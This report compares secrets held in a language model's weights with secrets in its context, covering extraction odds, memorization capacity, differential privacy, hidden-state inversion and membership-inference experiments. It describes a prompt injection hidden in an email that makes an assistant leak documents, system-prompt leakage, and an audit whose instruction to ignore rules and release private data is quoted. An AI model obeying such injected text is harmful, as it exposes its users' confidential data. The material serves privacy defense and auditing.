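# Secrets in a Language Model's Weights and Secrets in Its Context: Extraction, Revocation and Audit

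## The two places a model can hold a secret

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Firms and public bodies now use such models on personnel files, contracts, source code and internal policies, much of it confidential. That material can end up in the model's weights, which are the numbers that training fixes and every later call shares, or in its context, which is all the text the model receives for one call. Where a secret sits affects its owner's control over it, meaning power over who can get it out, whether the owner can take it back, and whether anyone can check where it went.

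### How information gets in

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early on, the model's predictions are close to random. The training software takes the probability p that the model gave to the actual next word and uses −log p as the error. For every weight w, it then works out which direction would reduce the error and moves the weight slightly that way, replacing w with w − η · ∂(−log p)/∂w, where η is a small step size. Repeated over an enormous body of text, these steps produce a model that predicts well. The effect of the sentence about turning left is spread across weights that also carry the effect of everything else in the training data, so the finished model has no separate entry for it.

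Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller set of documents chosen for some purpose. It is the usual way for a company to get its own data into a model's weights.

OpenAI concludes that its models keep no copies of their training data. That is true if a copy means a file, but a secret's owner worries about whether the model's weights are enough to regenerate the text. Machine learning researchers discuss this as memorization. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines memorization as the encoding of specific training data in the weights, and notes that the word often also covers getting those data back out. The two are worth distinguishing because a model may have memorized a passage that nobody has yet found a way to elicit.

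Text in the context does not change the model's weights. On each call, the model uses those weights to compute a response from the context it is given. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because the application sends the earlier messages again with each new one.

Several parties usually contribute to one context. The operator, the company that builds an application on the model, starts it with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. The user's messages follow, and the application may add documents and the outputs of tools. Labels mark which part is which, but *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) points out that these labels are conventions and that nothing in the architecture separates the parts. The model receives one stream of text and has to infer which pieces carry authority. An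 instruction such as "never reveal this" in a system prompt is therefore one more sentence in the stream, and whether the model obeys it depends on training.

Retrieval means fetching documents from an outside store and placing them in the context when a query needs them. *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities (DSK), describes the usual process. The operator first cuts its documents into short passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors, and a database stores each vector with its passage. When a user asks a question, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, a search component finds the passages with the nearest vectors, and the application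 attaches those passages to the question and sends everything to the language model. The application builds a new prompt this way for every query.

Tools add text to the context in a similar way. According to AWS's guide *Implement effective data authorization mechanisms to secure your data*, the model never runs a tool directly. It outputs a request, the application makes the call on the model's behalf, and the result comes back as text in the context.

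### What remains afterwards

A trained model is a set of files that people copy to each server that answers calls, to backups, and, if the developer releases the weights, to the public. Anyone who fine-tunes a copy creates another model that starts from the same weights. A secret in the weights is therefore carried into every copy and every model fine-tuned from one. AWS tells its customers that the only way to remove such data is to retrain the model without it. Researchers are looking for unlearning methods that take less computation than retraining. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

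The model keeps nothing from its context, but the systems around it may keep a great deal. Providers often cache the intermediate results for text that many calls share, such as a long system prompt, to avoid recomputing them. Applications log prompts and responses. *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists inadvertent storage of personal data in log files among the privacy risks of retrieval. Consumer chatbots also save past conversations, and some extract "memories" from them, short notes that the application inserts into later contexts. The retrieval store also persists, with the original documents, the passages and their vectors. Deleting a document therefore means deleting it in several places, though each is an ordinary database or file at a specific location.

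Information in context can also end up in weights. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says that the company may train on individual users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. Customers of its business products and API have to opt in. Temporary chats are kept out of history, memories and training data. A sentence typed into a consumer chatbot therefore starts as context, may be stored, and may later help train another model. Whether it does depends on an account setting and the company's policy, since nothing about the technology prevents it.

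### Getting a secret out, taking it back, checking where it is

Extraction means getting a model to output information it holds, word for word or nearly so. Revocation means ending a model's or a person's access to information they once had, though it can't make a reader forget what they have already read. An audit is a check, by someone other than the model, of what information a model holds, received or used. The check has to come from outside because a model's own account of what it knows is also model output and may be wrong.

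Auditors also need different records to establish whether a model holds a secret, has received it or has used it. If an operator logs which passages the search component fetched, an auditor can establish what the model received. According to the DSK, such a log makes the input traceable, but how the model gets from input to answer remains opaque. An answer that the operator meant to rest only on the retrieved documents can include facts from the weights, and the answer may not show it.

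All three questions depend on whom the owner wants to keep the secret from. There are at least five candidates.

- A user who may use the model but may not see the data. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a paper from Microsoft, give the example of a firm that fine-tunes a model on its internal files, including pay policies, and then lets Bob, who does not work in human resources, use it. Bob might set out to extract the policies. He might also come across them by accident while drafting an email.
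- An outside attacker, who may have no account at all. In another scenario from the same paper, Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to an email. The sender has hidden instructions in the email, the assistant fetches documents that Alice is entitled to read, and the reply carries their contents back to the sender in disguised form. Alice may review the draft and notice nothing.
- Someone who holds a copy of the weights, through publication or theft. Ordinary users have black-box access, which shows them only inputs and outputs. This person has white-box access: the weights and the internal activations are open to inspection, further training is possible, and the operator's filters are gone. A secret that was only ever in the context is not in the files.
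- The operator's own staff, or those of the company that hosts the model, who may be able to read system prompts, logs and saved chats. Running everything on the premises keeps data away from the host. It does nothing about colleagues.
- The model itself. A developer may want a model to lack a dangerous skill, or not to have the answers to a test it will sit. Stopping the model from printing the information is then not enough, since information can shape what a model does without ever appearing in its output. The developer has to withhold it from the training data, from the context, or from both.

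### Strings, facts and skills

What counts as evidence of a leak also depends on the kind of secret. A password or access key is an exact string. If it appears in the output, it has leaked, and a computer can check this by comparing characters.

A fact is harder to filter because it can be worded in many ways. A filter that looks for the sentence "The company will close its northern office in March" will miss most paraphrases of it. Bhatt and colleagues stress that a fine-tuned model can disclose restricted material by paraphrase without having memorized any passage word for word. Scoring is also harder, because someone has to judge whether a vague answer gives the fact away, and a correct answer may be a good guess or an inference from public information.

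A model can piece together a skill or body of knowledge, such as how to find flaws in software, from thousands of documents that are each harmless alone. There is therefore no single sentence to look for, and deleting any one document changes little. The only test is whether the model can do the task, and a failed attempt may just mean that the tester prompted it badly.

Researchers like to use random strings as test secrets because it is easy to tell whether a model has revealed one. But Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, who use one in their own tests, caution that a model that reveals a meaningless code would not necessarily reveal sensitive data. It seems no safer to infer that a model that doesn't reveal the code wouldn't reveal sensitive data either. Results with random strings should provide some evidence about secrets that are facts or skills, but probably not much.

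### An access key and a policy document

The first of two examples is an access key, a string of 16 random letters and digits that opens a service. If the key is case-sensitive, there are 62^16, or about 4.8 × 10^28, possible keys. That is too many for anyone to guess the right one by luck, so a model that outputs it must have held it.

A company that trains a key into a model would almost always do so by accident, by fine-tuning on a code repository or an internal wiki that contains it. Anyone who can query the model may then be able to extract the key. The company could instead supply the key at each call, by writing it into the system prompt or keeping it in a retrieval store. AWS gives an example of such a store, a database that holds one secret key for the finance department and another for human resources. A search for "the secret key" returns both, but if the application attaches a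 filter naming the user's department, the search returns only that department's key. The application sends the filter in its request to the database, not in the prompt, so a cleverly worded question cannot alter it.

The remaining option is to keep the secret out of both the weights and the context. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a software security project, recommends moving credentials into systems that the model does not directly access. The model outputs a request to use the service, and the application, which has the key, makes the call. The model loses almost nothing, because it can benefit from the service without knowing the key. The key's owner can also cancel it at the service, which makes every copy in weights or logs useless.

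The second example is a confidential policy document of some 14,000 tokens, or around ten thousand English words, such as a company's rules on pay and their exceptions. Its owner has no way to cancel it. Training the model on the document would let it answer questions about pay without the text in its context, which makes calls shorter and cheaper. Alternatively, the whole document could be supplied at each call, which exposes all of it to anyone who extracts the context. Retrieving only the passages that seem relevant exposes less, but the DSK warns that retrieval can miss chains of conditions that run across distant parts of a text. The model might then receive a rule without the exception that appears twenty pages later.

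If the pay policy is kept out of both the model's weights and its context, the assistant can no longer answer questions about pay, and employees go back to searching documents or asking a colleague. Some of this loss is avoidable if the policy contains rules that ordinary software can apply. OWASP mentions a banking chatbot whose system prompt states the daily transaction limit. The bank's payment system can enforce that limit without the model having the figure.

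### The usual advice

Engineers and lawyers largely agree that confidential data belongs in access-controlled retrieval and not in training. AWS reasons that a model makes no authorization decisions, so anything in its weights can come out to anyone allowed to query it. Output filters do not help, because they take no account of who is asking. A retrieval system can check the user's identity before any text reaches the model. *Managing Cybersecurity Concerns When Fine-Tuning LLMs*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, also suggests retrieval as an alternative to fine-tuning. The DSK adds that an operator can easily update, delete and disclose what is in a retrieval store, but not what a model has learned. It therefore accepts that even especially sensitive personal data may go through a retrieval system, if the operator meets the other legal requirements and does not train on the data.

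Not everyone accepts that retrieval can replace training. Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft hold that fine-tuning embeds a field's knowledge more effectively and that retrieval works better as a complement to it. The DSK cites a Fraunhofer institute for nearly the opposite view, that fine-tuning can teach a model a style of answering but should not be used to teach it knowledge. If Bhatt and colleagues are right, following the advice to use retrieval instead will lower quality, and firms will keep training models on confidential files whatever the guidance recommends.

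Retrieval has its own weaknesses. In August 2026 the software security project OWASP issued a new list of the ten main risks for language model applications (OWASP, 2026). According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover hidden context. It also warns that customers who share a retrieval store may be able to infer things about each other's documents even when the login controls work.

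The advice therefore rests on several assumptions that should be tested: that people can in practice extract what a model was trained on, that permission checks confine retrieved text to those entitled to it, that deleting a document from the store ends access to it, and that the records left behind are good enough for an audit. People who give this advice also tend to compare retrieval with permission checks to training without any. Bhatt and colleagues propose a permission rule for training, under which a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document that went into it. Bob would never have had access to the model trained on the pay policies under that rule. A fair test of the advice must also compare retrieval with training that follows such a rule.

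## What theory says about leaks from weights and from context

The usual advice assumes that anyone who can query a model may be able to extract what it learned in training. The owner of a secret can often calculate the probability that a given prompt will extract it.

### The chance of extracting a sequence

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The probability p that the model emits a whole sequence t₁, t₂, ..., tₖ after a prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

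p = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × ... × P(tₖ | prompt, t₁, ..., tₖ₋₁)

For simplicity, this example treats each character of the 16-character access key as one token. A model that has never seen the key can do no better on average than 1/62 per character, so p is about 2 × 10⁻²⁹. If training has raised the probability of each correct character to 0.65, p is 0.65¹⁶, or about 0.001.

An attacker can try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p, then n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) uses this to give the chance of at least one success as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, a 50% chance takes ln 0.5 / ln 0.999, or 693 tries, and a 90% chance takes 2,302. Anyone with an account can easily script that many. The attacker also needs to recognise the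 right output, but an access key can be tried at the service it opens, and Hayes and colleagues note that phone and credit card numbers can be checked in similar ways.

Developers usually test for extraction with a single try. They give the model the start of a training passage, always take the likeliest next token (greedy decoding), and check whether the output matches the rest. This can miss much of the text that repeated sampling would extract. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first 36 times in a row and then ranked it second, so the greedy output diverged from the passage. Ordinary sampling reproduced the full 50-token continuation with probability 16.2%, or about once in six tries. Across 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from the smaller Pythia 2.8B, while sampling with a very large number of tries could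 extract up to 9%. Chance matches explain little of the difference. After 500,000 tries, 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of having been extracted, compared with 0.3% of emails from another collection that the model had not seen.

Counting only exact matches also understates the risk. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) examined a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B completed word for word with probability 0.143. Including two almost identical continuations raised the total probability to 0.358. This matters more for the policy document than for the key, because a copy of the document with a comma out of place is just as revealing.

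An owner who knows the secret and can see the model's token probabilities can compute p in one pass, without sampling. But the result holds only for one prompt and one sampling setting. A high p is good evidence that the secret is exposed, but a low p is weaker evidence that it is safe, because another prompt may give a much higher p and nobody can check them all. The formula also assumes independent tries, so it does not apply to a service that always returns the same answer to the same prompt, or one that blocks a user after 50 tries.

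### How much the weights can hold

The less a model's weights can store, the fewer secrets they can leak. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much weights can store. They defined memorization as the number of bits by which having the model shortens the description of the data. To exclude pattern learning from the measurement, they trained small models on random token sequences, which have no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they enlarged the dataset, the total that a model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights).

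Morris and colleagues regard this figure as a lower bound, since training may not find the weights that store the most. Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that found about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for another family of small transformers trained on random labels. The random-data models of Morris and colleagues had at most 20 million parameters, so applying any of these figures to a model with hundreds of billions is a long extrapolation.

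The differences between these capacity estimates hardly matter for a single secret. The access key contains 16 × log₂ 62, or about 95 bits, which would fit in 27 parameters at 3.6 bits each, or in about 120 at 0.8. A model with a billion parameters would have room for at least 8 million such keys. The policy document is larger, but even if each of its 14,000 tokens were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128,000, it would contain 238,000 bits, which would fit in about 66,000 parameters at 3.6 bits each. Limited capacity is therefore no reason to rule out that a model has memorized a particular secret.

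A model's limited capacity rules out memorizing all of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or around 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights can store 3.6 gigabytes, so they can't hold most passages word for word. In the experiments on real text without duplicates, extraction succeeded about as often on text from the largest training sets as on text the model had never seen.

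That result is about the average passage, and capacity does not determine which passages a model memorizes. Repetition is one factor that does. Hayes and colleagues found that phone numbers were easier to extract the more often they occurred in the training data, and Ahmed and colleagues have extracted books from production models. A company that fine-tunes a large model on a few thousand internal files, unlike a developer training on the web, has very little data compared with the model's capacity. In the random-data experiments, models with spare capacity memorized small datasets completely. Those models made far more passes over their data than a typical fine-tuning run would, so the experiments show that complete memorization is possible, but not that it usually happens.

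### Why accurate models memorize rare examples

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that memorization can be necessary for accuracy. He considers a learning algorithm that is trained on labelled examples and then has to label new ones. The examples come from many subpopulations, including a long tail of subpopulations so rare that the training set has only one example of each. The algorithm cannot distinguish an outlier from the only training example of a subpopulation that will come up again. If it ignores lone examples, it will mislabel new examples from the recurring subpopulations.

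Feldman's bound quantifies the error a learner incurs by not fitting training examples that are the only ones of their kind. The learner's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus τ × m, where m is the number of such examples it fails to fit and τ is the expected frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once in training. Suppose that 200,000 of a million training examples are the only ones of their kind, and that each of those kinds will make up one in two million future cases on average. A learner that fits none of them has an expected error at least 200,000 / 2,000,000, or 10 percentage points, above the best achievable. If the rare kinds almost never recur, τ is close to zero and ignoring them adds almost no error.

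Feldman's argument is narrower than its title suggests, because he counts an example as memorized if the learner is much more likely to label it correctly when it was in the training set than when it was not. A learner can do that without storing the example's text. In 2021, Brown, Bun, Feldman and colleagues proved a stronger result for tasks in which every sufficiently accurate learner must encode nearly all the information in many of its training examples, even the irrelevant parts. But they designed those tasks for the proof, and it is unclear how closely language modelling resembles them.

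The argument gives no reason to keep the access key in the training data. The key is a random string, which never helps to predict any other text, so deleting it before training does not harm the model. But if a pay policy states an exception once and the model does not retain it, the model will give the wrong answer to an employee whom the exception covers.

### Limiting the influence of any one passage

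Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one item of training data can affect the trained model. Bonnerjee, Yeon and colleagues (2025), in *How Private is Your Attention?*, give the standard definition. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one entry. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set W of possible results,

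Pr[M(D) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ W] + δ

With ε = 2, the ratio e^ε is about 7.4. If an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding on a model trained without a passage, its chance on a model trained with the passage is at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ. The guarantee covers every attack, including those by someone who holds the weights, whereas each measurement of p covers only one prompt.

Google has trained a one-billion-parameter language model this way from scratch, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). At each training step the software computes a separate weight change for every example, shrinks any change that exceeds a maximum size, and adds random noise to the total. Batches of about 518,000 examples keep the noise from obscuring what the examples have in common.

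The protection is very strong for a random access key that occurs in one example. An attacker who has never had any trace of the key has practically no chance of guessing it, and multiplying that chance by 7.4 still leaves it negligible. The attacker's chance of success is therefore at most about δ, or one in nine billion.

The guarantee covers only a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a secret may appear in several. Sinha and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate units, and that their sampling could include one document up to seven times. Applying the inequality once per copy gives a bound for repeated secrets. With seven copies, the ratio is e¹⁴, about 1.2 million, and the δ term grows to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is still good protection for a random key. With 13 copies, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The 14,000-token policy document would fill at least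 14 sequences. Each piece has the stated protection, but this calculation gives none for the document as a whole. These are worst cases, and actual leakage may be far smaller. When Sinha and colleagues prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, they detected no memorization, whereas all the earlier Gemma models showed some.

The loss in quality is large. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B and 6.0% for GPT-2, a model from 2019. Its developers say it performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found that VaultGemma was less factual than Gemma 3 1B when writing about artificial intelligence, with an average factuality score of 43.2 compared with 51.9. Gemma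 3 has a newer design, so privacy probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

A larger difficulty for a company is that the guarantee can conflict with the purpose of training. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about the pay policy wants the model to depend heavily on that document, and a guarantee for the whole document would prevent this. Differential privacy suits an owner who wants a model to learn what many files have in common, and whose secrets are in the files by accident.

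### Secrets that a model has to use

A similar conflict applies to secrets in context. If a model uses a secret, the probabilities of its responses to at least some messages must depend on what the secret is. A user who can detect the differences in its responses learns something about the secret.

How much the user learns depends on which questions the model will answer. Suppose the model holds the access key and answers only yes or no, always truthfully.

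- If it answers any question about the key, the user can halve the possibilities each time. There are 62¹⁶ possible keys, which is more than 2⁹⁵ and less than 2⁹⁶, so no strategy can guarantee success in fewer than 96 questions. Halving the options for one character at a time achieves this, with six questions for each of the 16 characters.
- If it only confirms or rejects a guess at a single character, the user needs at most 61 guesses per position, because the last option needs no checking. That makes 976 in total, and about 504 on average.
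- If it only confirms or rejects a guess at the whole key, the user may need all 62¹⁶ guesses. At a billion a second, that would take about 1.5 trillion years.

The output depends on the secret in all three cases, so dependence alone does not make a leak practical. Password checks rely on this, but a small change in what the system confirms can cut the time needed to find the secret from trillions of years to an afternoon.

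These counts assume that every answer is correct and stays within the permitted form, which a language model does not guarantee. Wrong answers slow the attacker down. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, each carries at most 0.53 bits, and recovering the key reliably takes roughly 180 questions. But a model also writes free text, and a single response can contain all 16 characters. An instruction to answer only yes or no may not prevent this, since Zoppi Serpa and colleagues found that about eight in ten models leaked a secret from the system prompt. Limiting the model to confirming or rejecting guesses of the whole key is dependable only if ordinary software makes the comparison, and then the model does not need the key.

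Random keys are also the easiest secrets to defend by restricting questions. Three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a pay band with eight possible values, and one is enough to reveal whether a company will close its northern office. The assistant's job includes answering questions about the policy document's contents, so a patient employee could rebuild much of the text from answers that are each appropriate.

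### Recovering a prompt from internal states

Someone who obtains the numbers a model computes while reading its context may be able to recover that context without asking the model anything. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that under certain conditions two different prompts almost never produce the same final hidden state, so in principle that state determines the whole prompt.

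For any two different prompts, the distance between their final states is a smooth function of the weights in a strong sense (real-analytic), so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. It is not zero for all weights, because some weights make the model attend to the first token where the prompts differ. Weights drawn at random before training therefore miss the zero set with probability one, so the two prompts do not collide, meaning they do not share a final state. A step of gradient descent cannot squeeze a region with volume onto a set without any, so training does not produce collisions either. A search of about 5 billion pairs of prompts on each of several models also found no collisions.

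Their recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in one layer. Because the first state depends only on the first token, the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. A 20-token prompt for GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000, takes at most about a million trials, whereas guessing whole prompts could take 10⁹⁴. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 of their test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search and recovered up to 97.5% of 10-token GPT-2 prompts without error. Most of their failures were on common function words, so they most reliably recovered the parts of a text that an owner would want to hide.

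The theorem assumes weights with unlimited precision, but real models round their numbers. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, notes that the proof doesn't cover low-precision training or the common practice of clipping large weight changes. Rounding the hidden states to 8 bits produced no collisions in von Strauss's samples, but rounding to 4 bits produced a few. The size of the final state also limits what it can distinguish. In Llama 3.1 8B it consists of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, while prompts as long as the policy document can differ in up to 238,000 bits, so some of them must share a final state. SIPIT uses the states at every position, which together have enough bits to avoid this limit. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the final state alone to future work.

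The theorem matters to those who run the servers or break into them, but it is no use to an ordinary user, who sees only output text. Providers store a key-value cache, which holds numbers computed from the hidden states for each token. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes three ways to reconstruct a user's input from such a cache, one of which has the model restate the cached text. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports a case in which an attack on a middle layer of Llama 3 recovered most of a 4,112-token prompt from a medical consultation, with a token-matching score of 86.9 out of 100.

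Adding noise to a hidden state before storing it does not seem to be an easy way to protect it. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tried 1,536 noise settings and found none that kept the stored state both moderately useful and moderately private. The attacker in these tests had to pick the original text out of a set of candidates. One noise design held a naive attacker to a 7% success rate, but an attacker who knew the shape of the noise succeeded every time. Bell tested one state from one layer, and a full cache is probably harder to protect because it contains much more.

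Owners should therefore treat caches and stored activations as copies of the prompt. If the access key was in a system prompt, deleting the prompt and the logs does not revoke access while a cached copy of the prompt survives. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that hidden states should carry the same data protection duties as the text. They contrast this with the Hamburg data protection commissioner's position that a model's weights do not contain personal data. That position concerns training data, not prompts. No equivalent theorem could hold for training data, because there are far more possible 15-trillion-token datasets than possible settings of 8 billion weights, so many datasets must lead to the same model.

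## Experiments that put the same kind of data in weights and in context

Theory shows that both weights and context can leak secrets, but it doesn't show which leaks more in practice. The ideal experiment would fine-tune one copy of a model on confidential documents, give another copy the same documents as context, and run identical attacks on both. Few studies, if any, do all of this. Several do part of it, but they differ in what they count as a leak.

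### Inferring that an item was there

The weakest leak in these studies is membership inference, which is deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data or its prompt. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a game in which the attacker tries to guess a hidden bit that is 1 if the item was in the data and 0 if it was not. Unlike extraction, which gives the attacker new text, membership inference requires the attacker to already have the candidate item.

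Membership inference is almost useless against the access key, since anyone who can submit the right key already has it. It is a much more serious threat to a clinic's patient records, where being on the list may itself be the secret. It can also recover a secret that has few possible values. An attacker who has a colleague's whole personnel record except the pay band can write one version for each of eight bands and see which one the model responds to differently.

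An attack gives each candidate a score and flags those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more members but raises more false alarms, so researchers usually fix the false alarm rate and report the share of members caught. Random guessing catches 0.1% of members at a 0.1% false alarm rate. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that an overall membership score can hide leakage concentrated in a few records.

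### Four examples in a prompt, hundreds in training

Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) come closest to a direct comparison in *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning*. They used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on four text classification tasks. For each task they built 1,000 prompts containing four labelled examples each, and kept the 50 most accurate prompts that had no examples in common. They then fine-tuned GPT-2's last layer and a classification head on enough examples to roughly match the prompts' accuracy. On film reviews, fine-tuning on the whole training set still did not match the accuracy of the best prompts, so they used weaker prompts for that comparison.

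The attacker submits a text and reads the probability the model gives to the correct label. A high probability suggests that the text was one of the examples.

| Task | Examples in the prompt / in training | Members caught at 0.1% false alarms, prompt / fine-tuning | Members caught at 10% false alarms, prompt / fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (agnews) | 4 / 512 | 22.2% / 0.1% | 66.1% / 10.5% |
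| Inference from a passage (cb) | 4 / 16 | 27.2% / 5.1% | 63.2% / 32.5% |
| Film reviews (sst2) | 4 / 5,536 | 13.7% / 0.2% | 40.2% / 16.7% |
| Question types (trec) | 4 / 32 | 1.9% / 0.3% | 22.1% / 25.8% |

At the strict threshold, the attack identified at least five times as many members in prompts as in training data. On news topics, it did no better than chance against the fine-tuned model. The gap was less consistent at a 10% false-alarm rate, where fine-tuning leaked slightly more than prompting on question types. Detection rates also varied greatly from prompt to prompt, partly because each prompt had only four members.

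Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Differentially Private In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation for why a few examples are so exposed. They treat a prompt with examples as if the model took one step of training on them before answering. For a task with two labels, 0 and 1, the probability of label 1 for a query x is then

p = σ(W₀x − η Σᵢ (σ(W₀xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ·x)

Here σ converts a number into a probability, W₀x is the model's prediction without examples, η is a step size, and yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ. The product xᵢ·x measures how similar the example is to the query. A text is usually far more similar to itself than to anything else, so when an attacker submits one of the examples, that example pushes the prediction unusually strongly towards its label. Zheng and colleagues expect the push to be hard to detect with around 32 examples. The derivation covers a simplified form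 of attention, so it makes the pattern plausible but doesn't establish it for a full language model.

Fine-tuning on 512 examples similarly dilutes each one's influence, because each moves the weights a little and the others move them in other directions. Duan and colleagues also kept the version of the model that did best on separate validation data, which tends to limit memorization.

The experiment therefore matched the prompt and the trained model on accuracy rather than on the amount of data they used. Each example in a prompt was more exposed than each example in training, but the prompt needed only four examples, and the other 508 news items were never given to the model. That could make the prompt the better choice for an owner who wants to protect as many people as possible. Although the attack caught 22% of members, an attacker who also tested all the other news items in the training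 set would get at least ten false alarms for each true hit.

GPT-2 is old and small, and it is hard to say how the other limits affect the results. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models leak more when training changes more of their weights, and also when those weights are close to the output. Training only the last layer changes fewer weights, which should reduce leakage, but those weights are close to the output, which should raise it. Duan and colleagues found that a smaller GPT-2 leaked more about its prompt than the XL version at similar accuracy, which would suggest that current models leak less. But *LeakDojo* (2026), a study of attacks on retrieval systems, suggests that models that follow instructions better may leak more of their retrieved documents. Both could be right, because a more capable model may react less to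 any one example and still be better at repeating it on request.

Many services do not return label probabilities, but this is only a partial defence. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) attacked applications that choose their examples by retrieval. Their attacks query the application with the opening words of a text and do not need the model's own loss. They often worked even when the attacker had only a paraphrase of the text.

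Prefix tuning is an intermediate case. It leaves the model's weights alone and trains a short list of vectors that the software places ahead of every input. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. For one kind of planted secret, the average leakage score without differential privacy was 7.4 for prefix tuning and 3.0 for LoRA. With differential privacy at ε = 8, the scores fell to 1.6 and 1.5. Like Duan and colleagues' result, this suggests that material placed ahead of the query is easier to detect, although these vectors are trained numbers and not text.

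### Planted secrets in supposedly private prompts

Duan and colleagues propose splitting the examples among several prompts and averaging the answers. With 16 prompts, the attack's success fell close to chance, but each query required 16 model calls. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces an audit that can test defences of this kind against a worst case.

In each trial, the software decides at random, with even odds, whether to include a planted secret, such as a random string, among the examples. The auditor knows the string but not whether it was included, and uses a query designed to make the model answer differently depending on whether the string is there. The auditor then guesses from the answer whether it was included. Accuracy of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means a complete leak.

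Choi and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4.1 with three levels of defence. Two were protective instructions based on winning entries in a security contest. The third had GPT-5 inspect each answer and replace it with "None" if it revealed sensitive information. An ordinary attack, which told the model to ignore its instructions and release private data, got past some of the protective instructions but never past the GPT-5 filter. The auditor's query defeated all three defences on all three models.

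The filter failed because it looked for secret content, and the answer was an ordinary label that contained none. Only the choice of label depended on the secret. This result is strong evidence that instructions and output filters do not hide whether an item is present. It is much weaker evidence about whether a user could read out an unknown text. The ordinary attack failed against the filter, which suggests that reading out a text is harder.

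Methods with differential privacy did better. One divides the examples among many calls, counts the answers, adds noise to the counts and releases the answer with the highest noisy count. The auditor's success rose with the permitted ε, as expected. But accuracy stayed below that of ordinary prompting even without noise, because each call includes only some of the examples. Splitting the examples also reduced measured leakage without any noise, which supports Duan and colleagues' proposal. The auditor in these tests saw the result immediately after the noise was added, which gave it more information than a real user would have.

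### Recalling the same secret from either place

In *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the same facts in a model's weights and in its context, to study memory rather than privacy. They invented words and facts about them so that the models could not have learned the answers earlier. In one condition, the model had 50 examples in its context when it answered. In the other, they updated all its weights on the same examples for 2 or 20 steps and then removed the text.

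All four models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, answered all 300 questions correctly from context. They answered fewer than 1% correctly from weights after 2 training steps and 2% to 5% after 20. One model trained for 200 steps still answered only 4.67% correctly.

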